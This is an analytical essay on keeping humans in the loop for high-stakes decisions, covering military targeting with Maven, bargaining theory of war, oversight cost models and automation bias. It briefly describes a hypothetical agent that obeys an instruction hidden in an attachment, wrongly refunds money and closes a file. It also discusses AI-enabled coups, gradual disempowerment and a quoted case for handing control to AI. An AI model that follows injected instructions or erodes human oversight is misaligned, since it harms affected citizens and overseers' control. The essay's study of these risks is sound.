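# Keeping humans in the loop for consequential decisions: what the argument requires and where it breaks down

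## What a human in the loop is, and which decisions are at issue

A human in the loop is a person who must approve each decision of an automated system before it takes effect. Many governments, companies and campaigners want one wherever software helps to settle high-stakes questions about resources, war or peace. They argue that a person guards against outcomes that are worse for every party than another available outcome.

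The phrase "human in the loop" is older than the AI systems people now apply it to. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) connects it with remotely operated machinery, where sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends back commands, and a human supervisor can be part of this circuit. In everyday speech, though, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. Policy discussions use the phrase in both senses, so it can be unclear whether the person controls anything or is only kept informed.

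### One strike, from data to action

In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised a decision of this kind in North Carolina. An AI program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted the soldiers to confirm the choice. They judged it correct, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

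Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme, begun in 2017, for bringing AI into military intelligence and targeting. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. Combined with the account of US targeting in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), it gives a fair picture of how a strike comes about and where a person can step in:

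1. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed Maven from 179 data sources. Someone can correct an outdated record at this stage, or add a building to the no-strike list.
2. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst can reject the label.
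3. Once a user has picked a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and choose differently. A lawyer advises the commander on the likely consequences.
4. The commander, or someone with the commander's authority, approves the strike or refuses it. This is the person whom most people have in mind when they speak of a human in the loop.
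5. The weapon hits, and operators watch the effects through their sensors. They can call off later strikes, but not this one.

Approval is the fourth step, and a mistake can enter well before it. During the war, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to press reports cited by Defense One, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the school building had once belonged to the military base next door and had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. If that account is right, the error was in the data at step one, and nobody at a later step caught it. Defense One infers that Maven had made targeting faster than people could verify it. That is plausible, but the outdated record could also have misled a slower process.

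### In, on and out of the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the definitions the US military uses for weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, an activated weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. A guided missile that steers itself towards a target the pilot chose counts as having a human in the loop, because the definition depends on who selects the target.

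The same distinctions apply outside the military. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a human in the loop as someone who reviews and approves an automated system's actions before it executes them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. If an overloaded officer fails to respond, a strike goes ahead when the officer is on the loop but not when the officer is in it.

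One machine can combine several of these arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. Sometimes the arrangement is only a setting. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a description of a weapon system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers. So it is hard to say much about a whole system's "human in the loop" without specifying which decision the person controls, and at which setting.

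People can also exert control before or after a decision. A no-strike list or a cap on the sums a payment system may send limits the system in advance. A weekly review of the logs comes too late to change the decisions they record, but it can change later ones.

An overseer is the person whose task is to check a system's decisions and change them where needed, whether in the loop or on it. Baum and Laux use the word only for the on-the-loop role. They argue that if a process cannot run without a person's approval, that person is part of the process, and that approving is a different job from checking. They accept that one person can hold both jobs, as the commander at step four does, but they expect the jobs to conflict.

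### Decision support

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." The quotation opens a study of military decision support by CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University. Decision-support software supplies information, rankings or options, while a person formally decides. Maven is the best-known example. CSET's own case studies cover resupplying artillery units with ammunition and the 72-hour cycle in which staff plan air sorties.

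Cooper's statement can be true and still leave open how much the software has settled by the time a human decides. A commander who works from a list of targets can remove one from it, but the list doesn't show what the software failed to detect, or a better option that it ranked too low to appear on the screen. Similarly, a benefits officer who reviews only the claims that an algorithm flags doesn't see the claims it let through. Final authority covers only the options presented, and the people who built the system and chose its data helped determine those options.

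How much this matters depends on whether the person could have reached a judgement without the machine. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who receives a computed risk score with a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display. The judge can weigh the score against the case file and the defendant's conduct in court, while the surgeon has much less against which to check the tissue boundaries the display draws. A commander is somewhere between the two, probably closer to the surgeon when the screen provides the only view of the target.

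Opinion on military decision support divides along similar lines, though none of the three sources discussed here disputes that a human formally decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that well-designed tools may help reduce civilian harm, provided that people still determine whether an attack is lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is more pessimistic, and argues that opaque systems that substitute statistical inference for qualitative judgement erode a decision-maker's ability to apply the law at all. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a legal study of the Israeli military's reported use of such systems since October 2023, finds that these tools increasingly help identify and nominate targets, and warns that this could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

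### Which decisions are consequential

The argument for keeping humans in the loop concerns decisions that have large stakes, are hard to reverse, and affect people who had no say in them. Few people would insist on human approval for every film recommendation.

Reversibility affects when a check has to happen. A review the next morning may be enough for an action that someone can easily undo, but a check on an irreversible action is useful only beforehand. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) set a rule that a system may carry out reversible actions by itself within a budget, while irreversible ones wait for review. They add that reversibility depends on an action's effects in the world, not on the database, since the recipient of a recalled e-mail may already have read it.

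When the people affected by a decision have no say in it, the overseer may be the only person in the process who could object on their behalf. Someone who lives beside a wrongly chosen target, for example, has no chance to object, whereas a shopper can ignore a bad recommendation.

As an example of a decision about resources, Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an Indian public office whose AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) handle citizens' complaints. One agent mistakes an instruction hidden in an attachment for a real one and passes it on. Another then refunds 5,000 rupees to someone not entitled to it and closes a file that should have stayed open. The sum is small, but the stakes grow with the caseload, and the citizen whose file was closed may not learn why.

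For a peacetime counterpart to the strike from a machine-made list, suppose two states have agreed to a ceasefire. One of them uses software to sort reports from sensors along the ceasefire line. The software classifies an explosion as an enemy attack, though it might equally have been an old mine. The government has to decide whether to return fire, and its decision will affect people on both sides of the line. If fighting resumes, correcting the sensor log later will not restore the ceasefire.

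### Errors, overrides and real oversight

An overseer is useful only if they notice when the system is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, makes that less likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, people either act on the system's bad advice or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. An analyst who confirms a target despite seeing what looks like a playground inside the yellow box has made the first mistake. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into "crucial and even obvious errors", using cases from Tesla's driver assistance, airliners and military air defence.

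An overseer overrides the system when they depart from its recommendation. Overriding a correct recommendation is a false veto. Suppose that a system makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and that the overseer overrides nine, of which six were wrong and three were correct. The overseer's detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that they override, is six in ten, and they have made three false vetoes. Each false veto does harm, for example by leaving a real attacker unopposed or a family with a valid claim unpaid. A second overseer might also override nine recommendations but catch only one error and make eight false vetoes, so the number of overrides alone cannot distinguish the two overseers.

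Oversight is real when a person reliably changes wrong decisions, and nominal when the person is formally in charge but has little effect on what gets decided. An official who clicks "approve" on every case provides only nominal oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work (2026)* follows Baum and Laux here and concludes that a gate which someone passes as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". When an organisation advertises a human in the loop who has no evident effect, Wilson and colleagues call it humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They suggest asking what difference the person makes and what evidence there is for it.

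That evidence is hard to get, because an override rate close to zero fits both an overseer who approves everything without checking and a careful one whose system is nearly always right. Baum and Laux point out that someone who watches a system and rightly leaves it alone is still overseeing it, because they would have stepped in had the output been defective. Whether oversight is real therefore depends on what the overseer would do when the system errs. Nobody can establish that from a log of approvals without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

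### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Automated systems now work faster, in greater volume and over longer tasks than a person can follow. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Each person in the newer cell was therefore responsible for roughly a hundred times as much output. A rate of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, is less informative. Planners had probably prepared much of the target list beforehand and many people shared the work, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on a target.

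Civilian work is moving the same way. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. By the end of the year, agents often finished work that would take a skilled person a day or more. As it works, an agent writes out reasoning, chooses tools, changes plans and exchanges messages with other agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that users cannot meaningfully review all this as fast as it appears. Many agents ask for permission, but so often that users stop reading the requests closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

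On September 16, 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled military decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems (2026)* described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop as confidence grows. One, speaking about the energy industry, looked forward to a time when "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". For an interviewee in defence surveillance, national law rules out that move, whatever the technology can do, because it requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

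## The argument that human involvement prevents outcomes that serve no one

People who want humans in the loop often have war in mind. Political scientists have closely studied war as an outcome that serves no one, meaning that every party could have done better. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is destructive and they could agree on a settlement without fighting first.

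### War as a costly lottery

Fearon treats war as a lottery in which both sides lose something by taking part. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100 to whoever holds all of it. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 20 from the fighting itself. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A, and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B. Together they get 60 from territory worth 100, because the war uses up the other 40.

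| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A takes 45, B takes 55 | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| A takes 60, B takes 40 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A takes 75, B takes 25 | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Any split that gives A between 40 and 80 is better than war for both. More generally, if the whole prize counts as 1, p is A's chance of winning, and a and b are A's and B's losses from the fighting itself, then the bargaining range (the splits that both sides prefer to war) runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more settlements that both sides prefer to war.

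These values are averages, calculated before anyone fights. If A fights and wins, it ends up with 80, more than the even-handed 60. The war was still wasteful because each side lost 20 by fighting, and both would have been better off if A had taken the whole territory without a war.

Fearon's result assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, that the prize is divisible, and that neither side would prefer a coin toss for everything to a guaranteed half. Fearon considers these assumptions mild, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception to the last.

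Many harmful decisions fall outside this definition. When software wrongly rejects a family's benefit claim, the family loses but the treasury keeps the money. A person who checks such decisions protects one party against another, which may be a good reason for human involvement, but is different from preventing outcomes that serve no one. A missile that hits a school by mistake fits the definition, because it kills children and gains the attacker nothing.

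### Five premises

The argument for human involvement is that a person can steer the parties away from war and into the bargaining range. For that to work, five things have to be true:

1. An outcome exists that is better for everyone.
2. The person can see it, and can see that the system's recommendation leads somewhere worse.
3. The person wants the better outcome.
4. The person has the power and the time to choose it.
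5. The other side does not undo the choice.

Fearon's model supports the first premise. The other four are less secure, because states with rational leaders still sometimes go to war in his model.

Advocates have several reasons to think a person makes those four more likely to hold. A person may catch an error, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a missile warning false. A person has a stake in surviving, which a program may not have. Waiting for someone's approval slows events and leaves time to telephone the other side. People can also refuse orders, and an institution that needs many people to run it has to keep at least some of them content. One of these reasons can fail while another holds. For example, a tired officer who misses a software error might still refuse to fire on a crowd.

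### Private information

Fearon gives three causes that could keep rational leaders from a bargain both would prefer. One is that each side has private information about its own strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to lie about it.

Suppose that A makes a demand, which B can either accept or fight over, and that A is unsure how much a war would harm B. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the harm is 20, in which case B will accept any demand up to 80, and a one-in-four chance that it is only 5, in which case B will accept any demand up to 65. A can demand 65 and get it for certain, or demand 80 and get it three times out of four, with a war worth 40 to A otherwise, for an average of 70. A therefore does best to demand 80 and accept a one-in-four risk of war.

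A human overseer in A's government with the power to veto that demand would approve it if they were careful and loyal to A, because there is no error to catch. If B then turns out to be the tougher type, the war leaves A with 40 and B with 35, when a 60–40 split would have been better for both.

Asking B doesn't help either, because B would say it was willing to fight whether or not it was. Fearon proves that if announcements don't directly affect payoffs, A's best demand in this game stays the same whatever B announces (setting aside cases in which A picks its demand at random). He finds the same pattern in July 1914, when humans with a great deal to lose were involved at every point. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But Germany's foreign secretary, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg",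 and the warning had little effect. Meanwhile, the German chancellor concealed how strongly Germany backed Austria, so the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that these bargaining failures come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not fix them by default. For the same reason, handing the decision back to a person may not fix them either.

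A human check can help more when one side has miscalculated. Suppose that B's software puts B's chance of victory at 0.9 when it is really 0.4. War then looks worth 70 to B, and since A won't settle for less than 40, no split of 100 satisfies both. A reviewer who asked where the 0.9 came from might restore the bargaining range. Fearon suspects that such mistakes, which arise because war is complicated, may explain more disagreements about relative strength than secrets do. His evidence is that he knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances because the other side refused to back down. If he is right, a check would have many mistakes to correct, but leaders' apparent failure to revise their estimates is also a reason to doubt that human reviewers would correct them.

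Sometimes the secret is real and valuable. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could not have persuaded the Russians just by praising its own army, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

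### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's second cause is a commitment problem. Here both sides know everything relevant, but at least one would have a reason to break the deal later, and no authority exists to stop it.

He compares first strikes to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and fighting would lose each side 20 whoever wins. If A would win with probability 0.85 by attacking first, but only 0.40 if B attacked first, then striking first is worth 85 − 20 = 65 to A and 60 − 20 = 40 to B. A peaceful split would have to give them 105 between them to keep both from attacking, which is more than the 100 available. In general, no peace can hold without outside enforcement once the gain in A's chances from going first exceeds the two sides'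 combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of what they are dividing.

First-strike advantages matter for the claim that human approval makes things safer by slowing them down. If both sides slowed their attacks, and each could verify that the other had, a surprise attack might gain less. But suppose only A has to wait for approval before it shoots back, and the delay cuts its chance of winning after B strikes first from 0.40 to 0.30. B's first strike is now worth 50 instead of 40, so A's caution makes B more tempted to attack. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, and notes that even the leaders of 1914 did not reason this way. He thinks they mostly shrink the bargaining range and so make other problems harder to solve.

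A shift in power creates a harder problem. Suppose the territory yields 100 every year, and both sides value a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment today. A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 this year but will be 0.7 from next year on. A war would cost B 200.

- If B fights now, it can expect 60 a year for good. That is worth 600 today, or 400 after the cost of the war.
- If B waits, A will be strong enough next year to demand 90 of every 100, and B will do no better by fighting then. Even if A gave B the whole 100 this year, waiting would be worth only 190 to B.

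So B attacks. An agreement to share the income equally for ever would have been worth 500 to each side, more than either could expect from the war. But A cannot bind itself to keep that agreement once A is strong. Fearon's general condition for such an attack is dq − p > b(1 − d)², where p and q are A's chances of winning now and later, d is the value of next year's payment relative to today's, and b is B's cost of war in years of income. In the example, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.02, so the condition is easily met.

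An overseer in B's government who checked this calculation would find it correct. As Fearon explains, a declining state like B fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it fears being attacked later. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies his analysis to states racing to build powerful AI, and argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

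*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may soon gain a decisive advantage over a rival and wants to show that it would not abuse that advantage. The rival cannot observe the state's real intentions, so the state needs a signal. For example, it could give something up in advance, or commit itself in a way that would make it lose something if it later broke its word. A rule that a person must approve every attack could make the state's promise believable only if the rival could verify the rule and the state would lose something by dropping it. Otherwise, the state could replace an official who refuses with one who agrees. Human approval also conflicts with Thomas Schelling's point that a party can sometimes gain by limiting its own options, because it leaves a person free to reconsider a threat or a promise.

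Fearon mentions another remedy, in which the rising state gives away part of its new strength. European powers once did something similar by letting rivals make compensating gains. A government could choose to do this, but a person whose job is to approve or reject a system's recommendations could not.

### Stakes that seem impossible to divide

Fearon finds the third cause the least convincing, but it is probably where a person could help most. If A and B are fighting over a throne, A gets either 100 or nothing, and neither lies in the range from 40 to 80. But they could draw lots. A lottery that gave A the throne with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and they would avoid the costs of war. Fearon reports that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts, and that in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

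Software that ranks military options will not include buying a disputed island unless someone has put that option on the list, but a person can think of it anyway. However, other people often block the compromise. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, two candidates could in theory have taken turns as king, but Fearon judges that this would have been domestically unworkable. An overseer might well see the better outcome and still be unable to get anyone to accept it.

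Defenders of human involvement can reply that they want it to prevent the extra wars that software might start, through a false alarm or two systems reacting to each other, and never expected it to abolish the causes of war. In the ceasefire case described earlier, where a sensor system may have mistaken an old mine for an attack, both governments could want the peace to last. An officer who telephones before firing back might save it. This is a good reply, but it narrows the argument, because a person is much less useful when the two sides' interests conflict than when the software has made a mistake.

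### Whose interests the overseer serves

We have assumed so far that the overseer wants what is best for their own country. Fearon assumes the same of leaders, but he says he is setting aside the important possibility that leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm.

In the original war over a prize of 100, A's leader might personally feel only 5 of the 20 that the war costs and expect a boost in popularity worth 15. War would then be worth 60 − 5 + 15 = 70 to the leader. If B's leader is in the same position, war is worth 40 − 5 + 15 = 50 to them. The leaders would need 120 between them to prefer peace, but the prize is only 100, so no split can satisfy both. Yet a 60–40 split would leave each population 20 better off than a war would. Both leaders could therefore understand the system's recommendation to attack perfectly and still approve it.

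A stake in survival therefore protects people only when the person deciding shares their danger. A president in a nuclear crisis shares it at least in part, but an officer who approves air strikes from another continent usually doesn't. Smaller incentives can also leave people unprotected. If an analyst's superiors would blame them for letting a real target escape, but not for approving a false one flagged by the software, the analyst has a reason to approve.

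Removing the person does not necessarily close the gap, because someone chose what the software should aim for, and that choice can favour the leader just as much. Voters can at least remove a leader, and courts can try one. These are reasons to want someone accountable for a decision, but they do not mean that this person will choose well.

### People who refuse orders

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, as Won recounts in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (2025). Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances. Within two and a half hours of the declaration, the National Assembly passed a resolution demanding an end to martial law, according to Just Security. Yoon complied. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and a criminal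 court convicted him in February 2026.

Part of the explanation is that the people he relied on did not fully cooperate. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* describes soldiers and police officers who carried out the illegal orders "half-heartedly", and others who actively resisted. It contrasts this with 1952, when an earlier president ignored a similar resolution from the assembly. Nobody can say exactly how much the reluctance contributed, since the barricades and the quick vote mattered too. But the troops' slowness gave lawmakers some of the time they needed to get into the building and vote.

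The ability to refuse is a safeguard only if people use it, and others in the same chain of command obeyed. The police deployed about 300 officers. Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court also removed the national police chief, Cho Ji Ho, for carrying out the president's orders when he clearly knew they were unlawful.

In this case, the president had final authority and was the source of the danger, while the resistance came from people far below him. If the reason for keeping humans involved is that they can refuse, it supports keeping many of them in the jobs that carry out decisions, but gives little support to having a single person approve decisions at the end. It also explains a worry about automating those jobs, which Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about a paper he wrote with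 Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader whose orders go to machines needs fewer people to agree. If obedient robots had surrounded the assembly that night, nobody could have counted on them to carry out their orders half-heartedly.

Refusal can also do harm. Soldiers can ignore a lawful order to protect a minority, and officers independent enough to defy a president may also be independent enough to overthrow one. Engineers could try to build software that refuses unlawful orders, perhaps more consistently than soldiers do. But anyone able to change the software could make it obey those orders, so a would-be dictator would have reason to seek control of it.

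### Keeping institutions dependent on people

Jan Kulveit and co-authors extend this reasoning from soldiers to the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system setting out to seize power. The mechanism runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
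2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another, including making decisions. An organisation that keeps using people falls behind competitors that don't.
3. Institutions then have less reason to look after people. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies, for instance, has less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt.
4. Losses in one area make the others harder to correct. People with little economic power have less influence over politics, and so less chance of passing laws that would restore their economic power.

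On this view, a single decision to drop human approval may be sensible and harmless, but many such decisions together are dangerous. The argument also implies that a token approver achieves very little, because an agency that could run just as well without the person who clicks "approve" does not depend on that person.

The most detailed objections come from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if human labour became worthless, some people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income, and governments could tax what the AI systems earned. A small number of owners, executives and officials would likely hold most of the power, which is bad but does not disempower everyone. They would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and truthful AI advisers to warn them. The essay's guess is that a loss of power by all humans when AI systems do what their developers intend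 is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among a few, or a catastrophe from AI that does not do what its developers intend.

In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit replies that critics keep moving the burden from one system to another. Told that people may lose economic power, critics answer that the state will redistribute wealth. Asked why the state would still do that, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will make it. Each answer relies on a part of society that the same process is weakening. This is a fair criticism of some responses, but it does not really answer the point about the small group at the top, who would own the wealth and run the state themselves.

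The disagreement matters less to the question of human involvement than it might seem. If a dozen people approved every important decision in a country, there would be humans in the loop by any definition. But whichever side is right about the dozen, everyone else would have lost the protection that comes from being needed.

The same essay raises a deeper objection, that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want. It describes humans as "very flawed! Selfish, close-minded, incompetent," and warns that refusing to hand over control to such an AI could be a grave mistake. If that is right, a human veto would sometimes block outcomes that are better for everyone. The obvious reply is that someone first has to establish that the AI is aligned, and that a mistake about this could be impossible to reverse. Until then,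 a human veto offers some protection, and how much depends on how often the person would use it correctly.

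## When a human check lowers risk, in theory

A human check lowers risk overall if the errors the overseer catches would have done more harm than the overseer's false vetoes do. Engineers have compared people with machines on this basis for decades. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures, based on how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how much harm those mistakes would do, and how common failures are. With small changes, the method can also show whether to add a person to a system that already makes recommendations.

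### A simple cost model

Suppose that a system errs with probability p. An overseer has detection rate d, and overrides a share f of the system's correct recommendations, which is their false veto rate. Each error that gets through costs L, and each false veto costs C. Without the overseer, the average loss per case is p × L. With the overseer, it is p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × C. The check therefore lowers the average loss when

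p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × C.

The left side is the harm the overseer prevents, and the right side is the harm they cause.

In 10,000 cases with p = 0.01, d = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the system makes 100 errors and the overseer catches 80 of them. The overseer also overturns 198 of the 9,900 sound recommendations. About seven in ten overrides are therefore mistakes, but the check still lowers risk if L is more than about 2.5 times C. If the overseer catches only 30% of errors, L must be more than 6.6 times C.

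The ratio also depends heavily on how good the system is. With a false veto rate of 2% throughout, L has to exceed C by the following factors:

| System's error rate | Overseer catches 80% of errors | Overseer catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 67 |

If the system makes a tenth as many errors, the human check becomes roughly ten times harder to justify, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and about as many sound recommendations to overturn by mistake.

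The overseer's time also has a cost, which *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes in a rule for deciding when a person should review an item that software has read from a document. If an error costs 100, a review costs 2, and reviewed items are still wrong 1% of the time, review is worthwhile whenever the software is less than 97% likely to be right. If an error costs only 10, the cut-off drops to 79%. Using one confidence threshold for every kind of item is therefore usually a mistake.

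An overseer also can't simply decide to catch more errors without making more false vetoes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which treats how well someone can tell good recommendations from bad ones separately from how suspicious they have to be before they step in. Telling an overseer to be more vigilant may only make them step in more readily, without making them better at telling good recommendations from bad. In the standard version of the theory, if the overseer above became suspicious enough to catch 95 errors instead of 80, they would make about 1,045 false vetoes instead of 198. The 15 extra catches would be worth the extra false vetoes only if L were more than about 56 times C.

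A false veto rate of 2% also depends on the overseer giving some weight to the system's recommendation. If they ignored it, judged every yes-or-no case afresh, and got 80% of them right, they would still catch 80 errors, but they would overturn 1,980 sound recommendations. L would then have to be about 25 times C for the check to break even.

### Launch decisions and benefit claims

When a system recommends a strike, a missed error leads to a wrongful attack, and a false veto to a wrongful delay. A wrongful attack usually does far more harm, since it kills people and may start a war, while a commander who has waited can often still act later. If it does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful delay, even an overseer who catches one error in twenty is worth having at the error rate above.

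The error rate among the recommendations that matter may also be much higher than the overall error rate. Imagine a warning system that runs for 10,000 days, detects the one real attack, and raises four false alarms. It is right on 9,996 days, but four of its five alarms are false, so p is 0.8 for the alarms. With d and f as before, checking the alarms would reduce expected harm even if a wrongful delay did 100 times as much harm as a wrongful launch.

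Some delays do that much harm. If an attack is real and would destroy the means of replying to it, waiting could be disastrous. Expected value is also an average, which is hard to apply to a war that could happen only once, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria.

With a benefit claim, wrongful refusal and wrongful payment can both do great harm, and which one counts as a false veto depends on what the system recommends. Suppose that wrongly refusing a family does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one. If the system recommends refusal, L is five times C, and the overseer who catches 80% of errors is worth having. If it recommends payment, a false veto is a wrongful refusal, so L is a fifth of C and the same overseer does more harm than good. The overseer who catches 30% isn't worth having in either case. An agency that wanted to protect claimants might therefore have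 people review refusals and let the software approve payments, provided the other numbers stay the same.

Part of this case for a human check is a case for caution, which doesn't always need a human. If a missed opportunity counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful strike as a loss of 100, striking a target that is 95% likely to be genuine has an expected loss of 5, compared with 0.95 for holding fire. A programmer could write software that holds fire whenever striking has the higher expected loss. An overseer adds to this only if they notice something the system fails to detect or have information it lacks.

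### Errors that the person and the system share

The detection rate d depends on which errors the system makes, although the model treats it as a fixed property of the overseer. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are odd mistakes, of which the overseer catches 95%. The other 40 come from an outdated database that the overseer also relies on, so the overseer catches only 5% of them. The overseer catches 59 errors in all. If engineers then fix the 60 odd mistakes, the system is better, but the overseer catches just two of the remaining 40 errors and still makes about 199 false vetoes, so L has to be nearly 100 times C. A test that used only the odd mistakes would have put the detection rate at 95%.

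A check is independent if its errors don't tend to fall on the same cases as the system's. A second officer who reads the same false sensor data isn't much of an independent check, however careful they are, but someone who phones a witness near the sensor might be.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers yes-or-no questions on which a person and a machine each give a calibrated probability, which means that of all the cases they rate at 60%, 60% really are a yes. Most people are not this well calibrated. The paper proves that essentially the only kind of fixed rule for combining the two ratings that is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate of the two is one that always follows the same party.

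To see how this can happen, suppose that an analyst and a program each rate the chance that an explosion was an attack, in 15 cases:

| Cases | Analyst's rating | Program's rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | Attack |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | Attack |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | No attack |
| 7 | 30% | 30% | No attack |

Both are calibrated, and each alone would be right in 10 of the 15 cases. Two natural ways to combine the ratings are to average them or to trust whichever is further from 50%. Either rule gives "no attack" in all six cases where the two disagree, and is right in only 7 of the 15. Someone with records of past cases could get all 15 right, because they would know that here a disagreement meant an attack and a shared 60% did not.

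This result is about what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't mean that people and machines usually do worse together. Peng and colleagues say combination succeeds elsewhere because of independent judgements and data on how the parties' judgements relate to each other and to the outcomes. Few organisations can guarantee independence, and collecting the data requires knowing what the right answers were. The one safe exception is when a calibrated person is completely certain that the machine is wrong, because following that person can't reduce accuracy. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because among the cases where the machine disagrees, the person may be right much less often than that.

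### Workload, deadlines and overseers who relax

No single overseer can carefully check 10,000 cases a day. If they have time for 1,000, chosen at random, they will see about 10 of the 100 errors and catch 8. Suppose instead that the software ranks its answers by uncertainty, and that 60 of its errors are among the 1,000 most uncertain cases. By checking those, the overseer catches 48 errors and makes only about 19 false vetoes. Checking the other 9,000 as well would catch 32 more errors but add about 179 false vetoes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that returns diminish in this way whenever people review the cases with the largest expected savings first. The proof assumes that the software's probabilities are calibrated and that the reviewer errs independently. Both assumptions would fail if the software and the reviewer relied on the same false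 data.

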